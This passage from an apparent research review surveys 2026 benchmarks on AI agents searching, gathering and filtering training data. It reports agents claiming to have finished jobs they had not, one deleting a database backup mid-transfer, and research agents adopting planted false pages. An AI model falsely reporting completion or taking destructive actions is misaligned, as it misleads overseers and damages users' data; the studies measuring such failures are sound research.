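The system with the most correct tables, a group of agents built on OpenAI's o3, scored 57.3 on cells but got 5.1 percent of tables entirely right. The conference version of *WideSearch* (Wong et al., 2026) reports a best result of 7 percent. Repeated attempts helped cell scores more than table scores. After 128 attempts per question with the model Kimi K2, the best attempt at each question averaged nearly 80 on cells, but fewer than 20 percent of the questions had produced a perfect table.

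Scores for cells have since risen. OpenRouter (2026), a company that sells access to many models, measured 84.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. But an agent can score high on cells and still get many tables wrong. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) tested twenty agents on 228 smaller tables in Korean, of about 64 cells each. One table had to list every low-cost airline flying in Korea, with its parent company, launch year, main hub and current fleet. GPT-5.5 identified which rows belonged in the tables almost perfectly, with an F1 of 92.8. Its F1 for rows with every cell correct was 53.7, and it got 19.3 percent of the tables entirely right. Across the twenty agents, neither more searching nor more spending closed this gap.

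GPT-5.5's mistakes in Ko-WideSearch must cluster, so that some tables have no errors and others have errors in most of their rows. If it got each row right 53.7 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete fewer than 1 percent of the smallest tables, which have eight rows, and almost none of the larger ones. It completed 19.3 percent of tables overall. The 53.7 percent is an F1 score, which is not quite the same as accuracy, but the difference is too small to explain the gap. Mistakes can cluster because some tables are harder than others, and because one bad decision can affect many rows, for instance when an agent takes all the fleet sizes from an outdated page.

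### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The assumption of a constant error rate is also doubtful. Sinha and colleagues tested it with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of common words, each paired with a whole number. At every turn it receives one word and adds that word's number to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by the fifteenth, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

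To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, a decline called context degradation. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy fell. A model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes, which the researchers call *self-conditioning*. This may happen because language models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. Sinha and colleagues also found the effect in agents that did household tasks in a text-based simulation, shopped online and answered research questions.

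Larger models degraded less. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but made more mistakes when it contained errors. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not make more mistakes, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

It is less clear that reasoning has solved the problem in general. *Contextual Drag* (2026) put failed attempts in the context of 11 reasoning models and tested them on mathematics, science, code and puzzles. The new attempts stayed close to the failed reasoning, even when the prompt labelled it as wrong. The effect was strongest in the smaller open-weight models, but frontier models also did somewhat worse. When gpt-oss-20b repeatedly revised its own answers, they got worse. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on difficult science questions and reports that they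 often repeated the particular mistakes in their context, becoming more susceptible as mistakes accumulated.

The conflict may come from how the model uses its earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues report that the reasoning models that kept a running total did not refer back to their old totals. In the experiments of *Contextual Drag*, the context held a whole line of argument that the model could follow again. Data gathering includes both kinds of work. An agent that judges a series of records can consider each one on its own. But when it revises a filter, it starts from the old filter and its reasons for writing it, so a wrong idea about what the target model needs could survive several revisions.

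### What a training set tolerates

Multiplying the chances of success overstates the danger for training data. If an agent collects 30,000 worked solutions and each has a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is practically zero. But the target model can still learn from a set with about 29,700 correct solutions and 300 wrong ones. If the errors are unrelated, they push the model in different directions, and the correct solutions outnumber any particular error.

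An error that affects every record is far more serious. For example, a conversion program might cut off the last line of each solution, which contains the final answer. All 30,000 examples would then teach the target model to stop before it answers, and another 30,000 would only reinforce the error. Gao and colleagues described a fault of this kind, caused by a wrong end-of-text setting.

Multiplying success rates is more useful when it is applied to the decisions that affect the whole dataset. The mathematics agent may make about 20 of these, including which sources to use, how to convert each one, what to filter out and how to weight the mixture. If it makes each decision correctly 99 percent of the time, it gets all 20 right in 82 percent of runs. At 95 percent, that falls to 36 percent of runs. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how an agent can process 200,000 records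 and fail because of a few lines of code.

Some errors do serious harm even though they affect few records. For example, a hundred reworded test questions make up only a third of one percent of a 30,000-example dataset, but they can contaminate the benchmark score. An agent that has lost its list of rejected sources can let in all hundred at once.

The harm from missing data also depends on what is missing. A single missing row makes a WideSearch table count as wrong, whereas a training set can do without thousands of randomly chosen examples. But an agent that stops early doesn't miss examples at random. If a repository lists problems from easiest to hardest and the agent reads only the first page, as in the store with more than 200 products, the target model never trains on the hard problems.

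### Where long runs break down

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for the task length at which agents fail. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measured a task's length as the fewest actions needed to complete it, so an agent's wasted steps don't count. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes at least eight actions. They lengthened tasks by inserting steps that the agent can't skip or by joining several tasks together.

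In more than 3,100 runs with versions of GPT-5 and Claude, performance declined as tasks grew longer, but agents did not all break down at the same length. An agent controlling a robot could fail completely once a task needed three actions in sequence, while web agents could handle a similar number. A language model sorted the failures into seven overlapping categories, and its labels closely matched those of human experts on a trial set of 40 runs. Planning and memory problems made up a larger share of the failures on longer tasks. One agent moving a database deleted the backup before the transfer was complete, and another forgot a restriction it had received earlier. Such failures matter more in data gathering than an occasional wrong record, because they affect everything that follows.

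In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues gave agents three environments with hidden rules to discover by experiment. In the most demanding setting, runs averaged more than 200,000 tokens and 400 tool calls. Human participants scored much higher than the agents. The task resembles data gathering in that the agent doesn't know in advance what it will find and has to revise its ideas as evidence comes in.

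*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested agents on 46 command-line jobs, such as reproducing a published experiment or repairing a program that analyses climate data. Agents had 90 minutes for each job. The grader gave partial credit and counted a job as solved at 95 percent of the full mark. Grok 4.5, the best of 17 models, solved 28.3 percent of the jobs, while the average was 6.4 percent. Of all runs, 62.8 percent earned some credit without solving the job.

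*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, extended the benchmark to 77 jobs and three hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 48.1 percent of the jobs and GPT-5.6 Sol 41.6 percent. The grader now marked the work every 30 minutes, and the marks showed that the work usually did not get worse over time. The average mark rose from 0.29 after half an hour to 0.43 at the end. The final mark was more than 0.05 below the mark at 30 or 60 minutes in only 65 of more than 1,100 runs, mostly in games and puzzles, where a later move can destroy earlier progress. Agents produced 58 percent of their solutions in the first hour and 21 percent in each of the next two, but they finish easier jobs sooner, so this slowdown doesn't show that the quality of their work fell.

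The agents were much worse at judging whether they had finished. Ninety-two percent of their claims to have completed a job came in runs that never passed. GPT-6 Astra typically made its first claim after seven minutes. The harness checked each claim and sent the agent back to work if the claim was false. A data-gathering agent usually has no such check on whether its search is complete, so it may stop before it has finished.

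Results on jobs that resemble data work were mixed. GPT-6 Astra solved all five jobs in document processing and data engineering. But 12 of the 24 jobs that no model solved required the agent to find and repair faults in an analysis.

A long run can also be a sign of a slow method. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a task's *work*, the number of operations it requires, from its *depth*, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read each result before choosing the next command. The researchers gave agents a fixed number of turns and told them the limit. Of the automatically generated tasks that a model could solve, 94 percent needed no more than three turns. They then built 105 deeper tasks, and none of six current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed half of them.

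A single program can filter 200,000 records, so that job has little depth despite its size. Repeated rounds of searching, training and studying the target model's mistakes have much more depth. The number of records in a job is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be for an agent.

### Growing time horizons and incomplete collections

Other measurements show very fast progress on long tasks. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are largely software. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

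In Sinha and colleagues' formula, an agent has to roughly halve its error rate per step to double its horizon in steps. If that simple model held for METR's tasks, agents would be halving their rate of uncorrected errors every 3.6 months.

An agent can lower that rate by making fewer mistakes or by repairing more of them. When it writes software, it can run the program, read the error message and try again. If it gets 1 item in 100 wrong but finds and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only 1 item in 1,000 stays wrong, and its chance of getting all 100 items right rises from 37 to 90 percent. But no error message appears when a list of airlines is missing one. In *WideSearch*, the agents left out correct items more often than they included wrong ones. Wong and colleagues observed that the agents often gave up after one failed search and answered with what they had.

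The two kinds of test also set different standards. People took 2.3 hours on average to complete a WideSearch table, much less than a horizon of 27 hours. But when ten people each worked alone on two tables, with no time limit, they got only 20 percent of the tables entirely right. The tables are therefore not comparable to software tasks that take just as long but have a test that a skilled person can pass.

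Some failures to gather data have little to do with the length of the task. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) found that about 78 percent of failed runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions with hard-to-find answers, went wrong during exploration, often before the agent had settled on a reliable search direction. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, most failed runs on the same benchmark ended at the context limit. These findings can both be true, because an agent that searches in the wrong direction will eventually fill its context window. A larger window would then let it search longer without making it more likely to change direction.

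Recent models still struggle with breadth. Claude Opus 5 had the best results on the professional research tasks in *DRBench Pro* (2026), with coverage of 61.9 percent for depth and 53.1 percent for breadth.

A data-gathering agent can check some of its work as a programmer would, by seeing whether its conversion program runs and how each checkpoint scores on the benchmark. Progress on software tasks should therefore carry over to much of the job. But neither check can reveal that a dataset the agent never opened would have been better.

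## What makes web sources noisy

Premise 3 is that the web sources an agent draws from are noisy. "Noise" covers at least eight different faults, and a defence against one may not work against another. For example, a program that removes duplicates will keep a false page, and a check for test questions will pass a dataset that nobody has permission to use.

Some noise harms only the training set, while other noise changes what the agent does next. Collecting the same problem twice makes the training set slightly worse but doesn't affect the agent's next search. If a web page wrongly describes a dataset as free of test questions and the mathematics agent believes it, however, the agent may skip its own check, copy the claim into its notes and look for more data from the same source. Filtering the training set will not correct those decisions, because the page was never in the training set.

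| Kind of noise | What it mainly harms | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachable or blocked pages | The agent's time and the coverage of the data | Find another copy |
| Irrelevant results | The agent | Compare each result with the request |
| Wrong or missing documentation | The agent | Open sample records |
| Incompatible formats and labels | The dataset | Test the conversion on samples |
| Duplicates | The dataset | Compare records by program |
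| False or machine-generated text | Both | Check against independent sources |
| Unclear licences | The right to use the data | Trace the data to its owner |
| Hidden test questions | The dataset, and the score that guides the agent | Search for overlaps and rewordings |

### Pages that do not load

In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) report the highest measured rate of unusable addresses. They needed live websites where they could record the effects of clicking and typing, and they took most of their addresses from existing text collections, about 618,000 from an English one and 64,000 from a Chinese one. A script could reach the websites at 15.7 percent of the addresses. Of those, 85.2 percent passed a check for banned keywords, which left about 13 percent of the original list.

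An agent that uses a search engine seems to run into far fewer dead pages. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, classified every step that the model MiroThinker-30B took on four sets of web questions. In 19,574 steps, the agent tried to open a nonexistent page 42 times (0.2 percent) and met a block on automated visitors 1,127 times (5.8 percent). Some of these steps were searches, so the rates per page visited are higher. A fixed list of addresses goes out of date because it isn't updated the way a search index is. WebWorld's figure is therefore a better guide to what happens when an agent finds a dataset that contains only links to its documents.

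Blocked pages rarely mislead an agent, but they can bias the data. If the sites with the best worked solutions block automated visitors, the training set will come from sites with weaker ones.

### Datasets that are hard to find, read or use

Many suitable datasets never appear in a search. On computer science tasks in *Multi-Disciplinary Dataset Discovery from Citation-Verified Literature Contexts* (2026), Google Dataset Search returned, on average, 2.7 percent of the datasets it should have found. A system that searched the passages where research papers cite datasets returned 47.5 percent. Papers often name useful datasets whose own descriptions don't match the search.

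The filtering Li and colleagues did to build the benchmark DatasetResearch gives a rough measure of how common poor documentation and unusable formats are. They began with 422 text datasets on Hugging Face, all of which required the owner's permission for access. They dropped 161 (38 percent) because the documentation didn't describe the data well enough. Of the remaining 261, they kept 104 and dropped the other 60 percent, which were meant only for the first stage of training or had no clear column of labels. These rates may differ for open datasets.

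Even a clearly named label may not mean what its name suggests. *Operating an Agent-Driven Dataset Factory* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes a dataset for predicting which airline routes will survive. A review found that when a carrier's code changed, the data could show one route ending and another beginning, even though the flights might have continued. A format check would not catch this because every field contains a valid value.

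*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1 percent of Hugging Face models declare their training data in their metadata. This makes it harder for an agent to get around poor documentation by finding out which datasets went into a good model.

Licence labels are no more dependable, since uploaders choose them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,015 Hugging Face datasets labelled with permissive licences, which allow almost any use. Only 3.5 percent included the full licence text, and 2.3 percent had both the text and a valid copyright notice. The popular dataset oasst1, for example, has the licence text but names no copyright holder. A label may be right even if the text is missing, but the agent can't easily confirm it. An unclear licence doesn't affect the target model's score, so an agent that works only to raise the score has no reason to investigate.

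### Copies, machine-written text and hidden answers

A mathematics problem may appear on a forum and in three public datasets that copied it from there. The rate of duplication depends on which sources the agent combines, and a program can count exact copies with little compute. Duplicates can mislead an agent that treats agreement between sources as evidence, because it may count four copies of one wrong solution as four independent confirmations.

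AI-written text has become common on the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected their estimates for errors by AI-text detectors. In August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. It was lower on government and university sites. The share was 11.6 percent on the few hundred websites most central to the network of links between sites, and 27.5 percent on the least central.

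AI-written text is a problem mainly when the agent needs human writing or when the text repeats an earlier model's mistakes. It can still be accurate, and a page that AI has only edited may be as accurate as any other. Choosing well-connected sites reduces the amount of AI-written text but does not eliminate it. The statistical correction estimates the overall share of AI-written text but does not identify which pages contain it.

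A search for copied text can miss test answers in the data. In one dataset from Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's system, the task is to predict wastewater violations, and the inputs include the previous year's outcome. Each row is legitimate on its own, but next year's row contains the answer to this year's. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka avoided the problem in their own tests by showing the predicting model one row at a time, but an agent that downloads the whole file can see the later rows.

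### False pages among true ones

In several experiments from 2026, researchers planted false pages among true ones. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, used GPT-5 to generate four small internets, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The articles concern invented organisations and events, so a model has to search for the answers. When a false article was added as the top result of the first search, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent and o3's from 48.4 to 16.7 percent.

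The agents could search without limit, but GPT-5 made hardly any more tool calls per question with the false article (about 6.6) than without it (about 6.5). The models also remained confident in their wrong answers. When people used the same search tool, the false article lowered their accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, but the group was small and answered questions about only one of the four internets.

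*DRNoise* (2026) tested newer models on 100 questions that no single true document answers. In one question, the agent must find the supplier that held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all its March shipments on time. It has to combine certificates with delivery records, and a second set of records leads to the same answer. The researchers then added one document, written like a trade magazine review, that names the wrong supplier. GPT-5.4's score fell from 81.7 to 15.7 percent, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 96.3 to 26.0 percent.

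GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record in every run, but its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5 when the false document was present. When given all the records directly, it answered all 100 questions correctly without the false document and 91 with it. So it could usually resolve the conflict when it had the evidence, but it tended to stop searching once it found a page with an answer.

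Telling GPT-5.4 in general terms to verify what it found raised its score from 12 to 28 correct answers out of 100. More specific instructions, which distinguished summaries from the underlying records, raised it to 67. But the person writing such instructions must already know what kind of mistake to expect.

A data-gathering agent similarly knows in advance that a dataset's description is a summary and its rows are the records. However, checking the description against a sample of rows is a weaker test than the one in *DRNoise*. Fifty good rows support a claim that the dataset's solutions are correct, but they are weak evidence that it contains no test questions.

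Models may accept misleading pages during a long search even if they can recognise them when shown them on their own. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), models classified planted documents as misleading when they examined them directly, but research agents still adopted the documents' conclusions. Checks before and after the research made this less common but did not eliminate it.

True pages can also mislead. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, rewrote benchmark questions slightly so that the answers changed, and added factual documents that answered the rewritten questions. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy on the original questions fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by up to 17.3. An agent gathering data could make a similar mistake by choosing a dataset of competition problems for the wrong age group because its description, though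 accurate, almost fits the request.

The researchers made sure a misleading page was present, so these experiments measure its effect but not how often an agent meets one on the open web. Each question also had a single answer, whereas in a task that involves twenty datasets, a wrong belief about one may do little damage.

### Context pollution

A bad page can keep doing harm after the agent leaves it if the agent has copied something from it into its notes. *Context Training with Active Information Seeking* (Huang, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2026) calls this *context pollution*. Unlike context degradation, it does not depend on the amount of text.

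In one study, an agent attempts a set of tasks using reference material that a second agent has collected. The second agent sees the results and edits the material, and it can search Wikipedia and browse the web. Neither model's weights change, so any improvement has to come from the material. This procedure resembles the data-gathering loop, with reference material in place of a training set.

In one trial, the task was to translate English into Chokwe, a language of central and southern Africa. Between steps 4 and 16, the second agent made a change of about 200 tokens, and the translation score collapsed. The agent kept adding and removing material until step 128, but the score stayed very low.

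The procedure itself makes recovery difficult. It keeps and edits only the latest version of the material, so the agent cannot return to the version that worked. The agent also cannot tell from a low score which entry caused it. In a trial with another language, Buginese, the agent repeatedly deleted and restored dictionary entries and did not discover that grammar rules and example translations worked better.

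Huang and colleagues' remedy is to keep several candidate versions. In each round, the agent revises every candidate in several ways, and the system scores the revisions on held-back examples and keeps only the best for the next round. It also scores the best version from the previous round, so it can "Do Nothing" if every revision makes things worse. The table shows average translation scores for five languages, where higher is better. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26.31 without any reference material.

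| Method | Without web tools | With web tools |
|---|---|---|
| One version, edited repeatedly | 31.13 | 29.68 |
| Several candidate versions | 31.31 | 34.51 |

Keeping several versions made almost no difference without web access, and web access lowered the score when there was only one version. Using both raised the score by more than three points, with about the same number of calls to the editing agent. On a benchmark of medical conversations, web tools lowered the one-version method's score from 0.463 to 0.448, while several versions with web tools reached 0.503. However, web tools slightly improved the one-version method on Kikuyu and made little difference to it on programming problems.

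Leaked test answers could also have produced such gains. Huang and colleagues had a model check whether the most widely useful items contained test questions along with their answers, and it found none that did.

Saving every earlier version of the dataset takes only disk space, so a data-gathering agent can always go back to the best one so far, but comparing versions takes a lot of compute. Huang and colleagues could score a candidate by having a model attempt a few dozen examples. The mathematics agent needs a training run for each candidate, so it can't explore many alternatives at once.

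### Requests for a dataset

DatasetResearch (Li et al., August 2025) was an early attempt to measure how well agents find training data on request. Each of its 208 requests describes a real dataset without naming it. The paper classes 51 requests as knowledge tasks, where the target model mainly needs facts, and 157 as reasoning tasks.

The researchers compared agents that search for data with agents that write it. The search agents returned five candidate datasets from Hugging Face, and the researchers used up to the first 1,000 examples of the first one they could download. The synthesis agents, built on OpenAI's o3, wrote 500 examples for each request. Only one of the two versions saw a sample from the real dataset. For the 20 hardest requests, the researchers also tested the "deep research" products of OpenAI, Google and xAI, which search the whole web over many steps.

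To score a dataset, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on it with fixed settings, tested the model on the real dataset, and divided its score by the score of the same model fine-tuned on the real data. A result of 100 percent means the agent's data worked as well as the original.

| Source of the data | Knowledge tasks (%) | Reasoning tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 10.4 | 11.8 |
| Search with GPT-4o | 41.9 | 27.5 |
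| Search with GPT-4o-mini | 12.1 | 17.4 |
| Written by o3, with a sample | 39.0 | 72.7 |
| Written by o3, without a sample | 37.9 | 67.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that search is better for knowledge tasks and synthesis is better for reasoning tasks. Their results support the claim about reasoning much more strongly. Synthesis led by 45 percentage points on reasoning tasks, while on knowledge tasks the better search agent beat synthesis by only three points and the weaker one was far behind it. Synthesis may also have had an advantage because o3 wrote both the requests and the data that answered them.

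The 20 hardest requests were chosen because GPT-4o's search agent did worst on them, so the subset favours synthesis over search. On these requests, the best deep-research product, OpenAI's, scored about 22 percent, and synthesis scored nearly 50 percent. These scores give little idea of how the deep-research products would do on an ordinary request.

The researchers also chose access-restricted reference datasets on Hugging Face so that a search agent could not simply download the answer. An agent that identified the right dataset would still have to use something else. The score therefore measures how good a substitute the agent can find, which is a harder task than most developers would set.

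Newer agents check their results more carefully. *From Intent to Improvement* presents AgenticDS, which turns a request into a list of requirements, such as the task, the licence and the training stage. It searches descriptions and follows links from models, papers and collections, so it can find datasets with almost no description. It discards a dataset only if the metadata contradict a requirement, and treats a missing entry as unknown. A language model then reads extracts from the description and, where available, sample records, and either accepts the results or has the search refined.

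On the paper's 200 requests, AgenticDS scored 18.9 percent higher than a commercial agent on a standard measure of the ten top-ranked results. The researchers also fine-tuned three base models on the five best datasets from each system, and the AgenticDS datasets gave the highest accuracy in mathematics, code and medicine. Following links made the ranking worse when the system ranked the candidates without checking them, but better when it checked them first. In Huang and colleagues' translation scores, extra sources also helped only a system that could reject them.

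### Failures on reliable sources

Agents also struggle when the sources are good. *WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first posted in August 2025, has 870 tasks on 29 websites, many of them official or well-established sources of statistics. An agent has to find the data, analyse them and sometimes act on the result, for example by posting it on a forum. The best agent in the original results completed 13.2 percent of the tasks, and an agent with GPT-5.1, added in the 2026 conference version, completed 22.2 percent. Six people with data science experience, given up to 30 minutes per task, succeeded about 90 percent of the time on a selection of tasks with known answers.

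Some failures involved confusing sources. One agent went to the website of the American Physical Therapy Association instead of the American Public Transportation Association. Another could not get an artist's release count from a music database, so it used a figure from Wikipedia, which counts releases differently. Other failures came from the agents rather than the sources. One agent repeated a search for dozens of steps although the page showed that the filter had not been applied, and another opened the right document but left the crucial figure out of its answer.

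Yu and colleagues similarly found that blocked pages, dead pages and unreadable media together accounted for 17 percent of the steps with an error. In 64 percent of those steps, the agent had used an unsuitable tool, for instance by entering a web address into a search engine or looking for a research paper with a Wikipedia tool. A language model classified many of these errors, so the exact shares are uncertain.

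Agents often recovered from such errors. On one of the four question sets, the agent answered 63 percent of the questions correctly even though 72 percent of the steps contained an error. On BrowseComp, only 25 percent of the steps contained an error, but it answered just 17 percent of the questions correctly. Poor searching, which cleaner web pages would not have corrected, did more lasting harm. In 100 BrowseComp runs with GPT-5-mini, the main problem was weak queries in 41, reliance on the short extracts in search results in 20, and stopping too early in another 20.

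### A dataset factory in operation

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's "dataset factory" provides figures from real operation. It runs continuously and turns public records into tables for statistical prediction tasks. One agent finds a source and proposes a task, a second writes the program that builds the dataset, and a third reviews the result. All three agents used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Ordinary software runs the program, checks the files and publishes the datasets that pass. These datasets are not text for training a language model, but finding, converting and labelling the data involve similar problems.

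In about 82 hours in November 2026, 54 candidates got through the first stage. The factory published 14 of them, deferred 37 and rejected 2, and 1 was still in progress at the end. Of the 37 deferred candidates, 35 never produced a finished dataset, usually because the program that was meant to build it kept failing. These failures may reflect the difficulty of the sources or the quality of the agent's programs. Only the other two deferrals and the two rejections came from the review of what the data meant. Each published dataset cost about $2.74 to produce, including failed attempts but not human labour.

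The automatic checks and the review still missed a serious fault in a dataset for predicting whether a company that wins a first research grant from a US agency will win a second-stage grant within four years. The program that built the dataset left out companies whose later grants had no recorded stage. Information from the outcome period therefore affected which companies were included, although the documentation states that no information about the outcome does.

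The reviewing agent approved the exclusions with access to the whole program but not the full text of that statement. Separate agents then trained prediction models on 12 of the published datasets, including this one, and completed every experiment. A dataset can therefore pass its checks and work for training even though its documentation is wrong. The factory publishes its datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face, where other agents searching for data may rely on that documentation.

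## Filtering and balancing what was found

By the end of its search, an agent usually has far more candidate data than it should train on. According to premise 4, it then fails to filter out the noise or correct the balance of the mixture. The difficulty of this task depends first on how much of the pool is worth keeping.

### What gets past a filter

Suppose the mathematics agent has 100,000 candidate problems, and 5 percent of them would help the target model. Its filter keeps 90 percent of the useful problems and rejects 90 percent of the rest, so it classifies 90 percent of the candidates correctly. It keeps 4,500 of the 5,000 useful problems, but also 9,500 of the 95,000 useless ones. Only 32 percent of the 14,000 problems it returns are useful.

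In general, let p be the useful share of the pool, k the share of useful candidates that the filter keeps, and w the share of the others that it wrongly passes. The useful share of the result is

pk / (pk + (1 − p)w).

When p is small, the useful share of the filter's output depends mostly on w. Keeping every useful problem would raise that share from 32 percent to only 34 percent. Reducing the fraction of useless problems that pass from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise it to 83 percent, because only 950 of them would then get through. The share also depends on the pool. If half the candidates were useful, 90 percent of the original filter's output would be too. An agent that tests a filter on a clean dataset can therefore overestimate how well it will work on a dirty one.

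A second filter can remove useless problems that the first one passed, if the two make different mistakes. Two independent filters, each as good as the original, would together pass 1 percent of the useless problems and 81 percent of the useful ones, so 81 percent of the result would be useful. Running the same filter twice achieves much less. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, Shrestha (2026) took a majority vote over repeated runs of one language model, which cost five times as much and raised F1 by 0.005.

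An agent can easily discover that its filter passes too much. If it reads 50 of the 14,000 problems that passed, about 34 will be useless. It is much less likely to notice what the filter has wrongly removed. The 86,000 rejected problems include 500 useful ones, so a sample of 50 has only a 25 percent chance of containing one. An agent that checks its filter by reading samples will therefore tend to make it stricter.

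### What a strict filter removes

Suppose 200 of the 5,000 useful problems ask for a proof, and the filter drops every solution without a final number. It could remove all 200 proofs and still keep 4,500 of the other 4,800 problems, or 90 percent of the useful problems overall. The target model would then never train on a proof.

Removing duplicates can do similar harm. In one run by Kang and colleagues, an agent discarded 20 percent of its pool as near-copies. The resulting model scored 31.5, compared with 32.2 for a model trained on a random selection. The agent noted that it had thrown out legitimate variations of the same question.

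Strict filtering also helps less as the pool gets cleaner. If 90 percent of the candidates were useful, the original filter would raise the useful share to 99 percent but discard 9,000 useful problems. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tested filters on a pool of this kind in *AutoData: Agentic Search for Pre-training Data Selection*, which is unrelated to the web-collecting system of the same name. The pool was ClimbMix, 400 billion tokens of web text that NVIDIA had already filtered and balanced. They used several methods to select 2.6 percent of its documents and trained models of five sizes on the selections.

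They measured how well each model predicted unseen text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The smallest model scored 0.9484 after training on a random selection. It scored 0.9605 with a filter that kept documents of medium predictability, and 0.9954 with a classifier that preferred text resembling simple explanations and answers to instructions. Both filters did worse than random selection at every model size. The comparison favours random selection somewhat, because the unseen text also came from ClimbMix and so had the same make-up as the random selection. But the largest model also did worse with either filter on a set of 22 ordinary language tests.

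Meng, Srikanth and colleagues then had agents search for better selection programs. Of the two best programs, one fills a third of the training set with random documents before scoring any, and the other fills half. Both score the remaining candidates on features such as length, variety of wording and predictability, and add random noise so that documents with slightly lower scores still have a chance of being selected. The gains over random selection were small. The best score for the smallest model was 0.9475. For the largest model, random selection still led to the best predictions of unseen text, although the agents' programs did better on the language tests.

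Filtering helps far more when the pool contains a lot of bad data. Kang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 8.77 million captioned images from the web and had it choose which image-caption pairs to use for training a model that matches images with text. The model's average accuracy on 38 tests was 0.125 with a random half of the pool, 0.134 with all of it, 0.147 with the strongest published filter they tried, and 0.166 with the agent's filter. So an agent can clean raw web data better than an established method when it can train a model to test each attempt. Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a general claim.

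### Whether models recognise bad data

An agent that cannot do a training run to test every filter has to rely on its own judgement of the data. *DCA-Bench* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this judgement on 221 cases of real faults that people had reported in datasets from eight platforms, including Hugging Face and Kaggle. In one case, the documentation lists 194 stories, but the file contains 190.

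Without a hint, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, found 30 percent of the faults. A general description of the fault, without its location, raised this to 52 percent. With the most specific hint, the best result was 78 percent. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in knowing what to look for. Success did not fall steadily as the files grew longer, so length alone does not explain the failures. However, the score hardly penalises false alarms, and a filter that raises many of them would discard good data.

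The models in that test date from 2024 and early 2025. In *SleuthBench*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and Alvarez (2026) planted faults in public tables and had six recent models analyse them with Python. The models correctly answered 83.8 percent of the questions about data quality, but only 41.9 percent of those about how individual columns affected an outcome. Asking about a particular kind of pattern is rather like giving a hint, and planted faults are probably tidier than real ones. The rise from 30 to 84 percent therefore reflects an easier task as well as better models.

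Simple programs do some of this work as well as language models. Shrestha tested a language model and a rule on deciding whether listings from two shops describe the same product, a task much like finding duplicates. The rule had an F1 of 0.950 and the model 0.948. A revised prompt that looked better on a small sample lowered the model's F1 to 0.914 on the full set. The model was better at spotting products listed under the wrong brand (0.833 against 0.721 for the rule), because it could draw on knowledge of which companies make which products.

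Even a filter that measures quality accurately can choose data that does not help the target model. In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 8 to 14 public datasets in each of six fields. They checked whether common quality and diversity scores, calculated before training, predicted the models' performance. Many scores predicted performance in only one or two fields, or correlated with it positively in some cases and negatively in others.

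The most dependable score compared each candidate dataset with a trusted dataset from the same field. It turns every example into a list of numbers and calculates

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are examples from the candidate dataset, y and y′ are examples from the trusted one, k measures how similar two examples are, and E is an average over many pairs. The result is close to zero when examples are as similar across the two datasets as they are within each. The score had a correlation above 0.70 with performance in mathematics, science and medicine, but these correlations are uncertain because there were so few datasets per field. No score was dependable in finance or law. An agent also needs a trusted dataset to use this method, and it may not have one in an unfamiliar field.

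### Data research by agents in 2025

*InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, October 2025) gave agents 20 research tasks taken from 14 papers. The agents ran their own experiments on servers with eight GPUs each and could submit several solutions per task. A basic solution scores 0, and the original paper's method scores about 80. The table gives the average final scores for data tasks and for designing training algorithms. Augmentation means extending existing data, for example by adding worked reasoning to answers. A *loss* is the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and a *reward* is the score that a model is trained to raise in reinforcement learning.

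| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GLM-4.5 | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data construction | 25.5 | 8.4 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
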